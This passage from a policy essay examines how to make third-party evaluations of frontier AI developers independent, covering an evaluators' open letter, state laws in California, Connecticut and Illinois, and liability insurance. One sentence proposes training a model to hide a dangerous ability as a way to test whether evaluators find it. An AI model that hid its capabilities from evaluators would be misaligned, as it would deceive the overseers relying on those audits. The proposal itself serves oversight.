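The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter appeared on 18 September 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to embed evaluators. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several heads of evaluation groups, such as Transluce's chief executive. Besides its rules on ownership and payment and its call for several evaluation organisations, the letter sets these minimum conditions:

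- Evaluators keep full editorial control of their reports.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board. They may publish their findings and evidence, subject only to temporary redactions that protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- Companies do not retaliate against unflattering findings, for example with lawsuits.
- Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

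The time limit on redactions may be the most useful of these terms. The list of permitted reasons would not have changed much in November, because "intellectual property" could cover most of what Anthropic removed. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up its competitors, and that reason weakens once they have discovered the same methods, so an agreement could require the company to justify each redaction again after a year.

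The letter lets the company choose its evaluators, and it provides neither an arbitrator nor anyone to check the evaluators' work. A company could therefore meet every condition in the letter and still invite only evaluators it expected to be lenient. The letter concedes that its list of conditions is incomplete and asks for such conditions to become enforceable standards.

### Official lists of evaluators

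California and Connecticut have begun to decide who counts as an evaluator. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The bill (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must consider whether an applicant is free from the assessed company's control, and must set procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest or misleading reports. Each IVO will report yearly on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

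An independent verification organization (IVO) may still charge the companies it assesses market rates, provided that the fee doesn't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, SB 813 would at one stage have protected companies from lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. The final act makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence.

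Connecticut's pilot is also voluntary. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, describes a system in which the state sets safety goals and private experts work out how to test for them. An April version of the plan gave the experts a larger role, according to an official analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Each applicant would propose its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets, for the state's consumer protection commissioner to approve. An IVO could attract more clients by proposing a lenient definition, so the pilot's rigour would depend largely on whether the commissioner's staff could recognise one.

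That version had two good safeguards. The commissioner could withdraw approval if a verified model caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm exposed a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. A company could use its verification as evidence in some private lawsuits, unless it had failed to make a correction the IVO required. The second safeguard would give the IVO some influence over repairs but no power to stop a release.

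An official list can exclude incompetent evaluators, but a developer can still choose the most lenient one on it. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each IVO to the kinds of work it has shown it can do, and review a random sample of its evaluations. They suggest secretly mixing test cases into evaluators' ordinary work, as forensic laboratories sometimes do. For AI, an oversight body could train a model to hide a dangerous ability and see which evaluators find it.

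Illinois requires an audit but has no such list. During the debate, state senator John Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor (CNHI, *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Legislators then clarified who could do the work, and the final act requires expertise in the safety of the most capable models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors must also be screened for conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

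The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The auditor's report must explain each failure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Sources describe the publication requirement differently, and the difference could matter to the public as much as the audit. Levi and colleagues write that the developer must also publish a redacted copy, while Crowell & Moring mentions only a "high-level summary".

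### Four evaluations compared

The table applies the minimum conditions to METR's autumn study of Anthropic, Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, an Illinois audit and a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. "Unclear" means the answer is not known.

| Minimum condition | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Illinois audit | UK AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Not met. Anthropic invited METR | Not met. OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff | Not met. The developer hires the auditor, with no official list | Met. The institute does the work itself |
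| Payment | Met. No fee, but free tokens | Met. No fee, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Partly met. No financial interest in each other; fee terms unclear | Met. Public money |
| Question and test conditions | Unclear whether METR recorded a plan in advance | Unclear whether Transluce recorded a plan in advance | Partly met. The act sets the question, but the developer writes the framework | Partly met. The institute chooses its subjects; advance plans unclear |
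| Access | Partly met. Interviews and internal data; refusals unclear | Partly met. OpenAI decides, but Transluce publishes refusals | Unclear | Not met. The developer can withhold the model |
| Editing | Partly met. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say so | Partly met. OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models | Unclear who decides on redactions | Unclear |
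| Disputes | Unclear | Partly met. A board committee can hear complaints, but it belongs to the organisation under review | Unclear | Unclear, but no law makes the developer give way |
| Checks on the evaluator | Partly met. METR discloses conflicts; outside review unclear | Partly met. Transluce follows AEF-1; outside review unclear | Unclear. The act sets standards, but apparently no body to designate auditors | Partly met. Ministers and Parliament oversee it; repeat tests unclear |

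None of the four evaluations is known to meet all the conditions. The public institute does best on selection and payment, but developers can refuse it any access. METR and Transluce had access because a company wanted them to have it. Of the four, only the Illinois evaluation is required by law, but the developer chooses who does it. A law could make evaluation compulsory, as in Illinois, and let a public body choose the evaluator.

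### Insurers with their own money at stake

LawAI proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to relying on independent verification organizations that developers choose and pay. An insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay for some of the resulting damage, so it has a reason to inspect developers carefully, demand better safeguards and charge careless ones more.

An insurer may also care about dangers that a single company would neglect. In another article, LawAI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner deciding whether to make her house fire-resistant thinks mainly of her own property, but an insurer that covers the whole street also gains from protecting the neighbours.

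In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) warns that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He expects that if many businesses had to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes or hardly study them, and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries.

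He would instead require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from an insurer they do not own outright. From conversations with insurers, he expects a few of them to offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of perhaps 6% to 10% of that sum. Beyond about $500 million, the market would probably fail. The government would then have to press the developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, or make existing insurers share the risk.

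His model is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its prices partly on what the inspectors find.

### Pricing a catastrophe that has never happened

Trout's history of insurance suggests that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they recognise but cannot measure precisely, and badly with those they never thought of. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of their premiums.

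AI catastrophes would give insurers far less to learn from. Suppose an insurer covers five developers and thinks each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. It would then expect a 95% chance of going ten years without a claim. If the true risk were ten times higher, the chance would still be 60%. After ten years without a claim, the insurer would therefore have little evidence of whether it was charging a tenth of the right price.

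Insurers are also struggling with smaller AI risks. AIG and others have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this to insurers' inability to see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more hopeful, describing cover worth billions as achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but it treats catastrophes from the most capable models as a separate problem.

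Insurance policies also have limits, so an insurer with $2 billion at stake loses the same amount in a $2 billion disaster as in a $200 billion one. Trout replies that companies' safety efforts probably stop increasing once the potential damage passes some level anyway. In an earlier paper, Trout (2024) proposed that governments insure developers against AI disasters and charge them according to risk, but acknowledged that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

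Investors could carry some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* argues for them. The bonds' price would give the public a running estimate of the danger. But bondholders have no better data on past AI catastrophes than insurers do, and they would not inspect AI developers' labs.

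Insurance would also create new conflicts of interest. An insurer pays when its customer loses in court, so it might prefer to keep the three attacks on Heron's filter out of any document that victims could use. A mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it covers, would break the Forum's rule against evaluators that AI companies own, although each owner would have a reason to worry about the others' carelessness. Koivula and Tlaie recall that German entrepreneurs founded such an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after an explosion in 1865, and that it grew into the TÜV safety inspectorates. Boiler inspectors could learn from their mistakes because explosions were frequent enough.

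An insurer that doesn't know the exact risk can still refuse cover unless a company adopts a particular safeguard, much as cyber insurers require customers to use multi-factor authentication. Insurance would therefore usefully supplement outside evaluation, but a premium is a poor substitute for a public limit on risks that nobody can price.

### What stricter independence would cost

A ban on everyone who has worked for a developer would be impractical because there are so few evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that would bar people from evaluating a company in which they or close relatives own shares. They could still evaluate that company's competitors, although a stake in a rival can also bias a report. A fund could also pay to train people from other fields as evaluators, but this would take years.

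More evaluators also mean more chances of a leak. If each team working inside a developer had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one such leak among five teams would be nearly 10%. The Forum's wish for several viewpoints therefore conflicts with security. A developer could admit one or two teams and let other experts question their full report under controlled conditions. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body check evaluators' security in advance and remove those who mishandle secrets.

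If companies don't choose their evaluators, whoever does could misuse that power. A government, for example, could send harsh evaluators to a company it disliked and lenient ones to companies it favored. Random assignment from an official list would make this harder, as would fixed terms for the people who run the fund. Kalkar and colleagues add that the oversight body need not be part of the government. But a private body cannot compel a company to pay or to open its files unless a law gives it that power.

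Random assignment would not help if everyone on the list thought alike. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be neutral but admit that political and ideological conflicts are much harder to detect than financial ones. It would be more practical to fund groups with different priorities and to let a critic propose a test the usual evaluators overlooked. People who worry about mass manipulation could then put their question to Heron even if the virologists considered it a distraction.

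Fixed costs would burden small developers most. A $500,000 limited audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company with $5 million in annual revenue. Illinois exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. That protects competition, but a small company can make a powerful downloadable model more dangerous by retraining it. A cheap public test could identify the few small developers whose models need a full evaluation, and the fund could pay for it.

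### What companies could do now and what needs a law

Developers and evaluators could meet several of the minimum conditions in their next contract. The evaluator can record a plan before testing and publish any refusals. The company can give up its right to edit or veto, limit redactions to listed reasons with an expiry date, and name an outside arbitrator. Donors or companies could commit several years of funding at once. None of this requires a regulator, and existing agreements contain parts of it.

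A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so only a law can make every leading developer pay into a fund, accept an evaluator it didn't choose, and keep giving evaluators access after an unfavorable report. A law is also the surest way to get the full report to officials and to protect employees who speak to evaluators.

Some of the legal powers already exist. The European Commission could assign evaluators under its power to appoint independent experts. Illinois can charge large developers fees to cover administering its law. Its legislature could extend those fees to pay for the audits and let a state agency assign the auditors.

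Illinois could also accept only auditors on California's list. But California's criteria are due by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement takes effect, so the first auditors may start work before either state has decided who is qualified.
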